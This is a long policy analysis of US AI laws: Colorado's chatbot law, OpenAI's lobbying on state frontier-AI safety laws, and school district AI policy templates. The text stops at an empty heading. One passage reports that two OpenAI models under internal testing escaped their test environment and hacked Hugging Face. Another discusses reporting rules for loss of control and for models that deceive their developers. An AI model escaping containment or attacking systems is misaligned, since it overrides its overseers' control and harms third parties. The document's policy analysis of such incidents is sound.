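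In May a Senate committee restored part of what the House had removed. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) exempts a feature within another product unless its design simulates emotional companionship or encourages dependence, or it belongs to a social media platform. Meta could no longer rely on the exemption for a chatbot inside Instagram. The exemption is more likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot inside an email program or a search page. The drafting is clumsy, because the amendment also requires that the exempt feature not be "a conversational artificial intelligence service", which is the category it is being exempted from. Read literally, the clause would exempt almost nothing.

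The committee also changed one word in the exemption for voice assistants. Under the House version, an assistant built into a device was exempt only if it couldn't produce sexual content or "maintain" a dialogue about suicide. The Senate replaced "maintain" with "encourage". An assistant that can hold such a conversation without encouraging it may now be exempt, and its maker would then have no duty to refer the user to a crisis line.

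| | Bill as introduced, February | House version, April | After the Senate's changes, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inside another product | Exempt | Covered, with exemptions for particular uses | Exempt unless designed for companionship or part of social media |
| Finding out a user's age | No duty | Must estimate it | Must estimate it |
| Preventing sexual content for minors | "Reasonable" measures | "Technically feasible" measures | "Technically feasible" measures, and a duty to stop the conversation |
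| Penalty per violation | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000, according to a supporter of the law |

The bill passed the Senate 24–11 on May 11 and the House 42–22 the next day. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 29 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The law's main duties begin on January 1, 2027. The official summary of the signed law uses the committee's definition of an operator, which suggests that the exemption in the same amendment also survived.

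The final penalty is harder to establish. On May 13, Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, put it at $1,000 per violation. Sixteen days later, the group's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) put it at $20,000 under the state's consumer protection act. The most likely explanation is that the Senate removed the bill's own penalty and left the act's general one in force, since the official summary of the introduced bill mentioned a specific penalty and the summary of the signed law doesn't.

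The industry got some of what it wanted. The signed law keeps an exemption for features inside other products, though it is narrower than the blanket exemption in the February text. The law's official summary mentions no right for families to sue, and it confirms that companies needn't disclose confidential information. But under the law, companies may not ignore their users' ages.

Montoya asked Polis to veto the bill. She objected mainly to the phrase "technically feasible", which Camacho had put in place of "reasonable" with a *House Floor Amendment* (2026). She argued that the phrase would let companies decide for themselves whether they had to protect children, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), and said technology companies had "undoubtedly" shaped the bill behind the scenes. Healthier Colorado read the phrase the opposite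 way, saying that it depends only on whether a system is capable of something, regardless of cost.

On the wording alone, Healthier Colorado has the better argument, since a company can defend a "reasonable" measure by pointing to the cost of a stronger one. But the House text didn't define the phrase, and a company will be the first to judge what its own system can do. The attorney general would have to show that the company was wrong, probably with technical evidence that the company holds. Senator Kyle Mullica voted for an amendment to address Montoya's concern. It failed, but he persuaded the Senate to require chatbots to shut down sexual conversations with minors.

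### Age checks and privacy

The Chamber of Progress also disliked the rules on minors, but for the opposite reason from the parents. Bagchi argued that even Hawaii's test, which critics thought too weak, could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about people's behavior. He said nobody can verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive".

This argument is only partly convincing for account holders, because a company that runs accounts often already knows a good deal about its users. It is a serious problem for the 13-year-old on the family laptop. To check her age, the company can ask for an ID or a face scan, or analyze what she types, and each method collects information about her and every adult who visits the site. The People-First bill reduces the problem by applying most of its protections to all users, but it still requires parental consent before a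 company processes a young child's conversations, so the company needs some idea of which users are children.

Colorado chose age estimation, which is less intrusive than demanding an ID but fits poorly with the "reasonable certainty" test that the House kept. If 100,000 people use a chatbot without logging in and 10,000 of them are minors, a tool that recognizes 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults would flag 9,000 of each. Each person flagged is as likely to be an adult as a minor, so the company could say it wasn't reasonably certain about any of them. It would have complied with the duty to estimate ages, but the rules for minors might still not apply to the minors it flagged.

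The company could treat everyone on the list as a minor. That would protect more children, but it would mean restricting 9,000 adults or asking them to prove their age, which is close to the outcome Bagchi warned about. How often companies face this choice will depend on what Colorado's attorney general accepts as a "commercially reasonable" method.

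## OpenAI and the state laws on frontier AI

OpenAI has promoted state laws written by legislators and urged each new state to match the earlier ones. These laws cover "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Workday, by contrast, wrote its own bill, and Google may have asked several states for the same edits.

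Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the plan in May 2026 in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, he wanted several big states to "come together and mirror each other", which would create a national standard in practice. He called this "reverse federalism" and modeled it on technology lobbyists' earlier success with state data-privacy laws. Privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because people couldn't sue under them. Lehane replied that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules because government oversight gives the public confidence in AI.

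By July, Lehane had a list of what the state laws should share: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned that adding much more would cause "policy creep", and argued that states shouldn't manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. The template therefore sets a maximum as well as a minimum for state laws. OpenAI supports states that copy it, but opposes the "patchwork" that states add to when they go well beyond it.

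### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. Developers must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and report serious incidents to the state. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it sets no safety standard of its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this a "very light-touch approach" in *SB 53* (2025).

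New York passed its RAISE Act late in 2025, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The table draws on the comparison in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
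| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

New York shortened the deadline but raised the casualty threshold, and its law covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Illinois combined California's lower threshold with New York's deadline and added the audit.

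Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test for one release. California would probably learn of it only if an employee spoke up, while in Illinois an auditor with access to the unredacted documents should notice.

The law lets each company define its own danger thresholds, so the auditor would have much less to report if the company had run the test but set its threshold too high. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits this conflict of interest by banning other financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the findings. The company may redact the report before publishing it, and the attorney general receives the redacted copy.

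Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives individuals no right to sue, but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

### The Illinois bill with a liability shield

OpenAI had first supported a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from civil liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land (2026), a developer could skip the protocol if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference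 between a new model's risks and those of a model it had already evaluated.

The bill's liability shield would have protected companies only in the worst disasters. Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a nerve agent. If the attack killed 90 people and harmed nobody else, their families could sue for negligence. If it killed 110, the families would have to prove that the developer had been reckless or had intended the harm.

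In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that intent or recklessness is not a common legal standard for highly dangerous activities. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for SB 3444, and a spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that a month later, Niedermeyer told the state Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved toward a harmonized national approach, and had been silent on the liability shield. Lehane called the blanket support an oversight, which may be true, but the shield was the bill's central provision.

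Nobody has publicly shown who drafted SB 3444. It would have let a developer comply by following the European Union's rules for powerful AI models or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had asked Newsom to accept nearly the same two alternatives in California. The similarity suggests that OpenAI may have influenced the bill, but OpenAI had published its request, so any drafter could have used it.

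Cunningham himself thought the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) records that the bill went to a committee on AI and social media on February 18. In May the legislature passed SB 315 instead.

### How much OpenAI's support mattered

In 2024, OpenAI's lobbyists urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than SB 53, and he did. The company then opposed SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both bills. OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

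Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed by removing the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns", and its summary of the opponents names trade associations but not OpenAI. OpenAI's request to Newsom succeeded only in part, because SB 53 lets the state recognize equivalent federal rules but doesn't list the European code as an acceptable substitute.

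The evidence of influence is better for New York. An early version of RAISE required audits, but industry opposition got that requirement removed. Calvin said OpenAI had pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with California's law, and Lehane said his team had particular success working through the two governors. A critic and the company's lobbyist therefore agree on how the influence worked, though Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered his decisions.

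In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 after private negotiations over the bill, so the endorsement itself probably changed little of the text. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists and took part in the talks. The sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier backed a bill that would also have required companies to publish child protection plans and made them liable for serious harm to children. She dropped it for SB 315 after negotiators identified "recommendations and red lines". Moore doesn't say whose red lines they were, but Anthropic had supported the stricter bill.

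The endorsement may have made SB 315 easier to vote for, but there is no way to measure that. The House passed it unanimously even though the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that defended Google's role in the chatbot bills, asked lawmakers to reject it. The group's chief executive told WIRED that the law would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

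California's Adam's Law, a chatbot safety act that Newsom signed in September 2026, is a clearer example of a company changing a law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors and then endorsed it, and its spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". According to Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026), Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. The law still makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harm, so OpenAI's involvement didn't produce a liability shield like the one in SB 3444.

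### Whether the laws weakened as they spread

Lobbying weakened the bills in California and New York, but the enacted laws became mostly stronger from one state to the next. Illinois restored the audits that both earlier states had dropped. The privacy laws that Lehane took as his model did not follow this pattern. It also surprised Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to push for a law without audits. He told Politico that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" and that OpenAI's earlier lobbying had been "extremely reactive and haphazard".

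Leading the Future, a network of political committees that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund, spent more than $1 million against the congressional campaign of RAISE's lead sponsor, Alex Bores. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that many of the state laws' requirements were "modest" relative to the scale of the technology.

States that copied California's text also copied a gap in it. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

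Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The legislature had narrowed some categories of incident to require actual harm, as a concession to the bill's opponents. Illinois copied the final definition almost word for word. Illinois's 72-hour deadline therefore wouldn't have applied to the hack unless it fell under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether the hack fell under that category.

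A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduces California's text too. A state that adopts this wording also adopts the narrow definition. The copying isn't evidence that OpenAI was involved in the bill, since anyone can copy a public statute.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the added costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had warned a year earlier about burdening small developers. Whether the objection holds depends on which companies the new duties would cover, since SB 53 already applies its strictest rules only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

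OpenAI has also supported bringing independent checks back to California. Forkast (2026) reports that on September 9 OpenAI endorsed SB 813, on independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors, while both bills awaited Newsom's decision. In a release from California Senator Scott Wiener's office the same month, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois, all legislators behind the state laws, called on AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing development, which goes beyond what any of those laws requires.

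### The federal standard

OpenAI still wants a single federal law. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). A year later the White House urged Congress to do so, arguing that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all. In his July essay, Lehane presented matching state laws as a step toward a federal one, because Congress could more easily adopt rules that large states already share. He also wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be central to testing the most advanced models, and he praised parts of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. If Congress enacted the states' shared rules and preempted everything else, no state could fix a gap like the one the Hugging Face hack exposed. The Illinois law already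 allows companies to follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits, a condition that full preemption would override.

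## School district AI policies and the templates behind them

School boards write AI rules too, usually with much less help than a state legislature has. Each American school district has a board, elected in most places, that votes on the district's policies. These policies bind the district's schools, whereas the guidance that most state education departments publish is only advice. In a summer 2025 survey by Education Week (2025), nearly half of the teachers, principals and district leaders said their district or school had no AI policy, and another 16% said their policy set no meaningful limits on AI in teaching.

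### Where a board finds its text

Many school boards look first to their state for AI policy. Thirty-five state education departments had published AI guidance by the end of August 2026, and some added a model policy that a board can adopt unchanged. State school board associations also write sample policies for districts, and Ohio's association has one on AI.

Law firms are a less visible source of templates. F3 Law (2026) gives clients a sample board policy, which they may use only "intact" and for internal purposes. In its opening section, the board recognizes that AI can "enhance student learning by improving the efficiency of education". A policy in one school board's meeting papers has nearly the same sentence, with "school district" in place of "Governing Board". Either text could be based on the other, or both could be based on a third.

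Other drafters offer their texts to anyone. The National Education Association's *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* (2025) comes from a teachers' union with 3 million members and has a blank for the district's name. Vendors publish templates as well. Securly, which sells software for filtering and monitoring students' online activity, offers a *Checklist for US K-12 School Districts Building AI Usage Policies*. eSpark, which sells learning software, includes a complete sample policy in *Adding AI to Your School District's Acceptable Use Policy*. The company discloses that it produced the text with help from ChatGPT and then had people review it.

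### Where a policy is compulsory

In October 2025, only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to have a comprehensive AI policy, according to Education Week. Ohio's requirement comes from the state's 2025 budget law, which the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce quotes in *AI in Education* (2025). The law required the department to write a model policy by December 31, 2025. Every school district, charter school and STEM school then had to adopt a policy by July 1, 2026, and could use the department's model.

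The quoted sections set no minimum content for a local policy, so a board could have met the deadline with a single page. But a board that waited until the department's own deadline had only six months to comply, and adopting the state's text was the safest way to do so.

Illinois lawmakers have considered a similar requirement. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*, would require every school board to adopt a policy by the 2027–28 school year. Unlike Ohio's law, it specifies some of the content. Teachers couldn't use AI to grade work that requires professional judgment, and the district would have to approve any AI model that teachers use with students or on student work. A separate law, which the legislature has passed, led to statewide guidance in July 2026, according to the Illinois State Board of Education's *ISBE Releases Statewide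 Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026).

### The layers inside Ohio's model

The department compiled Ohio's model policy from existing material, building on the *AI Toolkit* that InnovateOhio, a state office, released in February 2024 with The AI Education Project (aiEDU), a nonprofit. The toolkit describes the project as part of an effort to make Ohio "the most innovative and entrepreneurial state in the Midwest". A coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and officials then recommended that every district adopt an AI policy, and the legislature made that compulsory. The model policy doesn't name the businesses, so it is hard to judge what they contributed.

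The department cites federal law for its definition of "artificial intelligence," a state administrative rule for "generative AI" and the Ohio School Boards Association's sample for "AI tool." For sexual images shared without consent, it refers districts to another template, from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The definition of generative AI excludes auto-complete and spelling suggestions. It also covers only "internet-based" programs that use large language models, so an image generator running on a school's own computer might fall outside it. That gap does little harm because the rules on privacy and approval apply to any "AI tool", a much broader term. A board that copied only the generative AI definition into its own policy would lose that protection.

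### Who runs TeachAI

TeachAI first released its *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) in 2023, and no vendor's text is known to have influenced as many state documents. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, staffs and operates TeachAI. It leads the initiative with Khan Academy, the World Economic Forum, the testing organization ETS and ISTE, an association for technology in education.

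Code.org also provided TeachAI's seed money and planned to raise more from companies and foundations, according to Axios' *Code.org leads "TeachAI" push* (2023). TeachAI (2024) thanked six donors: Microsoft, the consulting firm EY, the Gates Foundation, and the foundations of Adobe, Cognizant and Infosys. It said these donors had also taken part in its advisory committee and working groups. Code.org has since renamed itself CodeAI, and CodeAI's *Visionaries driving our impact* lists an Amazon senior vice president as a board member.

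More than 100 organizations advise TeachAI. TeachAI lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the education company Pearson among them, but also both national teachers' unions, the National School Boards Association and Common Sense Media. By October 2024, 44 state education agencies had joined.

The toolkit is therefore a vendor-backed template, though an unusual one, because the vendors share the committee with groups that often oppose them. Its credited authors came from nonprofits, a research center and a European educational-technology alliance, and it lists none of them as an AI vendor's employee. The National Education Association, aiEDU and ExcelinEd, an education advocacy group with its own model policy, all advise TeachAI, so a board comparing templates may find that texts that look independent come from people who have already discussed the subject together.

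### What the toolkit recommends

Several of the toolkit's recommendations would be inconvenient for vendors. It suggests that contracts require software companies to disclose any use of AI and get the district's approval first, and that districts reassess products they already own, since an update may have added AI, such as a chatbot, after the original review. The sample guidance rules out programs that claim to detect AI-written work, because their accuracy is questionable, and forbids using AI to monitor teachers.

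The toolkit's main advice on whether to use AI is less neutral. It calls trying to enforce broad bans "a futile effort" because students with their own devices will use AI anyway, while those who depend on school equipment will fall behind.

This argument assumes that access to AI helps students learn. If a chatbot mostly does their homework for them, students who can't use it at school lose little, and the toolkit itself lists weaker critical thinking among the risks. A board decides what the district buys and what teachers may assign, and a ban on buying or assigning AI tools can work even though the district can't control what students do on their phones at home.

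The toolkit also recommends a readiness checklist that two associations of school officials developed with Amazon Web Services, which sells the computing services that many AI products run on. The checklist helps districts "prepare for implementing AI technology solutions", so a district that uses it is no longer considering whether to adopt AI.

### How much the states borrowed

Other states besides Wyoming have taken wording from TeachAI. Memon and colleagues found that some states reproduced its model guidance almost word for word, although TeachAI warns that its examples are "not meant to be copied verbatim". The toolkit's license allows noncommercial reuse, and an Oklahoma education official praised the toolkit because "everything there can be reused and modified". The 2025 edition in turn presents guidance from Georgia, North Carolina and Oregon as examples, so a state that copies the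 toolkit may be adopting other states' ideas.

Memon and colleagues collected the AI guidance of 35 states and Puerto Rico, totaling 1,539 pages, and matched its links and text against a list of known sources. They traced 5,351 references to 328 sources. Of the 36 documents, 28 cited TeachAI and 16 cited Code.org. Only 61 citations were to other states, mainly to a few that had published early, such as Oregon and Washington.

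These figures show how widely departments know of TeachAI, but not how much of its text they used. A document that links to the toolkit in a list of resources counts the same as one that reproduces whole paragraphs. The researchers separated borrowing from reference in citations to other states, and the same distinction would be useful for TeachAI.

They also tested whether a state's demographics, resources or politics predicted the topics its guidance covered, and found no relationship. We would expect this if departments worked from the same few outside texts. But with only 36 documents, the tests could have missed a modest effect.

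State guidance varies widely. Hawaii's is two pages long and doesn't cover how to evaluate vendors, while Illinois's is 408 pages long and does. No state lists parents among its document's contributors, and only five list students.

### Whether research shows vendor influence

None of this shows vendor influence directly. A vendor could have shaped TeachAI's wording, which a state could then have copied, but the citation counts can't show whether a vendor did so. Evidence about tone is mixed. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of the documents promote "personalized learning", a loosely defined idea that is also a common selling point for educational software. But two earlier studies they cite found that states present AI mainly as a risk to manage rather than a tool to bring into classrooms, an emphasis vendors would be unlikely to choose.

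Research on school districts has focused more on what AI policies permit than on who wrote them. For EdSurge's *Study*, researchers rated publicly available district and school policies on a five-level scale. The largest share, 44.3%, fell at the middle level, where students may use AI only when the teacher allows it. *How Are School Districts in California Responding to ChatGPT?*, a 2026 conference paper on five large districts, found a shift from bans toward policies that support AI in teaching. Los Angeles, one of the five, moved in the opposite direction a few months later.

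Adams, Rodgers and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Concerns*, used diffusion theory to compare the approaches of California, Florida, New York and Texas. This comparison can show that the states' policies resemble each other, but not who supplied the wording.

### Five texts compared

The table compares clauses in the two vendors' documents with those in Ohio's model, the union's sample and the *Student-First AI Policy*, a model for local districts that appeared in late 2026. The Parabola Center for Law and Policy wrote the Student-First policy with the Critical Internet Studies Institute and Fairplay, which also co-wrote the People-First Chatbot Bill. The entries for the Student-First policy are based on its published summary.

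| | Securly | eSpark | Ohio | National Education Association | Parabola Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the district will use AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence of learning benefits before use | None | None specified, but staff review "educational value" | None, but the tool must fit teaching goals | Data on effectiveness, or a trial | Independent evidence |
| What vendors must do with student data | Sign a data agreement and follow privacy law | Follow privacy law | Use only necessary data, keep it secure and follow the law | Have "thorough data protection practices" | Meet strict privacy standards |
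| Families can refuse | Only where the law requires it | No clause | No clause | No clause | Not in the summary |
| Recommends something its author sells | Yes | Not in the policy | No | No | No |

The first row matters because it shows whether a policy commits the district to using AI. Ohio's text makes it "the policy of the Board" that the district "responsibly integrate AI", so a board that adopted that wording and then approved no tools would be acting against its own policy. The union's sample also commits the district to AI, and to making every student "fully AI literate". The Student-First policy leaves the decision open, because no product reaches students until it has met the standards.

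### What a homework chatbot would have to prove

Suppose a company offers a district a homework chatbot. The company has a security certificate and will sign a data agreement, but it has no research on whether students learn anything from the chatbot.

The chatbot could pass Securly's checklist, because the review concentrates on data handling and terms of service. eSpark's sample policy sends the request to the district's technology department, which must consider educational value as well as privacy and security, but it doesn't explain how the department should judge whether a chatbot teaches fractions well. Under Ohio's model, districts consider whether the tool fits their goals, is accessible and is worth its cost, and a persuasive sales presentation could probably satisfy all three criteria.

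The union's sample would allow only a trial. The district would have to collect and analyze evidence "in a timely manner" and have an agreement to stop using the chatbot if the expected benefits didn't appear. This would constrain the vendor, but the clause sets no deadline. It also doesn't require independent evidence, so the company could produce a favorable study of its own and argue that the trial was no longer necessary.

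The Student-First policy would keep the chatbot out until independent evidence existed. It argues that education companies often claim their tools work without independent data to support the claim. But a careful study may take a school year, and by then the company may have replaced the model inside the chatbot. A strict board might never have evidence about the version on sale. Large companies could also pay for repeated studies more easily than small ones.

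ExcelinEd, founded by former Florida governor Jeb Bush, has sought a middle course with model legislation for states. Its *2025 AI Pilot Program Model Policy* (2025) would create state grants for districts to try state-approved AI platforms. Under its *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a state's education department would review tools and publish a list of those reviewed. The review would have to cover privacy, accessibility and fit with teaching goals. The department could also use vendor lists to "support and incentivize" adoption of the tools. In the February 2026 text, the section on educational efficacy was blank.

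ExcelinEd later filled that gap, according to its *Preparing Our Schools*. Vendors must now either meet the evidence standards in federal education law or accept contracts that tie payment to students' results. New tools can enter a state-run trial with independent reviews, and parents can opt their children out. The homework chatbot would probably enter schools this way.

The strictness of the first option depends on which tier of evidence under federal law ExcelinEd's policy accepts. The law has four tiers, and TeachAI's toolkit describes the lowest as covering new approaches with a rationale for why they should work. If the policy accepts that tier, a company could qualify with a plausible theory. A contract tied to results is harder to satisfy with theory alone, but the evidence is available only after students have used the product.

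### Student data

As written, Securly's checklist is stricter about data than Ohio's policy in several ways. It calls for districts to sign a data agreement with any AI vendor that handles student data and to seek SOC 2 certification, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. It also recommends an explicit ban on entering information that identifies a student and rules on how long the district keeps logs.

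The same checklist, however, recommends that districts look at the content of students' conversations with chatbots on school devices, and Securly's product shows "exactly what students prompt and receive". Students may tell a chatbot about an illness or trouble at home, so a complete record of their conversations would be sensitive data. Securly's requirements for data agreements and retention rules would apply to that record, but the checklist does not address whether the district should create it.

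eSpark's sample places most duties on students and staff. They may not give an AI tool personal or confidential information unless the district has approved it, and they must accept that there is "no right to privacy on the district's network or devices". The main data requirement for the tools is to comply with privacy laws such as the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which protects school records. Those laws apply whatever the district's policy says. The district, not the vendor, carries out regular security assessments.

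In the outline on its page, eSpark tells districts to define an impact assessment process for tools that automate decisions or play a large role in learning, but the full sample policy below it contains no such process. A board that copied the sample, which is the easier choice, would omit a safeguard that eSpark recommends. Either ChatGPT or a person may have dropped it, and a board member would notice only by comparing the outline with the sample.

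Ohio's rule that tools may access only "necessary" data is broader than a security certificate requirement and could restrict a vendor more. It is also harder to apply, because the policy doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. A company could argue that its chatbot needs a student's full history to personalize lessons.

### Whether families can refuse

None of the four full policies and checklists gives families a general right to refuse. Ohio's model provides for informing parents about how schools use AI. It also provides for an ongoing workgroup that includes teachers, students, board members and outside representatives "such as local businesses", but doesn't list parents as members. The union's sample requires the district to inform families and ask for their views. Securly's checklist mentions opt-outs only "where required by law", so it gives parents no new rights.

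Other templates let parents or students refuse the use of AI. The model policy from Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, requires schools to get parents' written consent before a student uses AI in class. Parents may withdraw consent at any time, and the district must tell them every year which tools it has approved, who supplies them, what data they collect and why. Day of AI's *Student Senate STUDENT FIRST Act*, a framework written by students, would let high school students refuse to use AI and receive an alternative assignment.

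These clauses would take a lot of work to follow. If six students in a class of 28 had no consent form on file, the teacher would have to prepare a second version of every lesson that uses AI, or drop AI from the lesson for everyone. Schools would also have to know which of their existing programs contain AI features, though supporters might reply that a district should know that anyway.

Ohio's model policy bars teachers from requiring a tool that the district can't provide, so no family has to pay for a chatbot subscription. The clause doesn't address objections to AI itself.

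### When the author sells the remedy

Securly's checklist advertises the company's products beside the tasks those products perform. A box for its AI monitoring product appears next to the advice on controlling access, and one for its safety alerts appears next to the advice on detecting signs of self-harm. The checklist also tells districts to review their policy every six to 12 months with AI usage data as "the primary input". A district that followed this advice would need monitoring software, from Securly or a competitor, to revise its policy.

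Securly's advice on blocking also favors the kind of product it sells. The company warns that blocking whole platforms sends students to alternatives the school hasn't seen, and recommends filters that respond to what students type. This may be right, but a district that blocked every chatbot would have less need for a product that reads students' conversations with them. A board can keep the useful steps and still ask, for each one, whether a cheaper measure would be enough.

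eSpark's policy text is less self-serving. It names no eSpark product and forbids anyone to use a tool until a senior official has given final approval. It also limits AI to "suggestions and recommendations" and leaves final decisions to people. Read strictly, that clause would stop a learning program from choosing a student's next exercise without a teacher's approval, which could restrict classroom software of the kind eSpark sells. The benefit to eSpark is more general. A district with an approval process in place is ready to buy, and the page offers more templates and a subscription to the company's newsletter.

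### The vendors' case

Vendors can reasonably say that districts need this help. In interviews for George Mason University's *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground*, district leaders described conflicting messages, little state or federal guidance, and encouragement to adopt AI tools quickly. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) points out that even helpful state documents leave districts "to wade through the sea of AI-powered tools" themselves. Securly's checklist is free and at least covers data agreements and bias.

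Securly also has a serious argument for monitoring. A student in crisis may tell a chatbot before telling an adult, and without automatic alerts the school might never know. The parents who sued chatbot companies after their children harmed themselves would recognize that danger. But the checklist doesn't address whether the alerts work well enough to justify reading everyone's conversations. To judge that, a board would need figures on missed cases and false alarms.

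Vendors sometimes accept obligations in negotiations, too. Microsoft signed an agreement on AI and school privacy with the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two national teachers' unions. The Parabola Center, which is deeply suspicious of technology companies, suggests that districts compare their own contracts with it. In early December 2026, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reported on the company's safety and privacy commitments, which came as campaigns to ban AI in schools were spreading. The commitments are no less useful to a district if the campaigns prompted them.

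### Templates for a pause

Groups without products to sell also disagree with each other. The Massachusetts Teachers Association is an affiliate of the National Education Association, but its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) takes a much harder line than the national sample. The Massachusetts union wants to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks. It calls "AI literacy", which the national union wants for every student, a Trojan horse.

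The union's toolkit gives local members texts to bring to a school board, including one resolution for a moratorium on student-facing AI, one for an approval policy, and one that combines the two. It also supplies contract language and sample requests for information, which a local union can use to pursue limits through bargaining if the board won't adopt a policy. The union is open about its own interest, listing job security among the things it is fighting to protect.

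Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) would pause student use for five years, with two exceptions. Fairplay published it in July alongside an open letter with more than 200 signatories. New York City and Los Angeles imposed their own restrictions in September, as Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas (2026) described in *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*.

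The Student-First policy is meant to follow such a pause with permanent standards. Its drafters consulted the Massachusetts union, the state's branch of the American Federation of Teachers and the ACLU of Massachusetts, among others. They suggest that residents ask their district whether its contracts with vendors are public, which AI products students already use and, if it accepts lower standards, why. Shaleen Title, who directs the Parabola Center, was still introducing the policy to the public on November 30, 2026, in an interview with Wintersmith and Rath (2026), *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*. Districts have had little time to try it, so nobody yet knows how many AI products could meet its standards.

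## New York City and Los Angeles schools halt student use of generative AI

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, disclosed on September 2, 2026 that they had halted most or all student use of generative AI for the school year. Both had allowed it the year before. Neither district is known to have worked from a template. The companies whose products they restricted could also reach students without one, by changing a default setting, giving away training, or adding AI to software that schools already used.

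### What each district stopped

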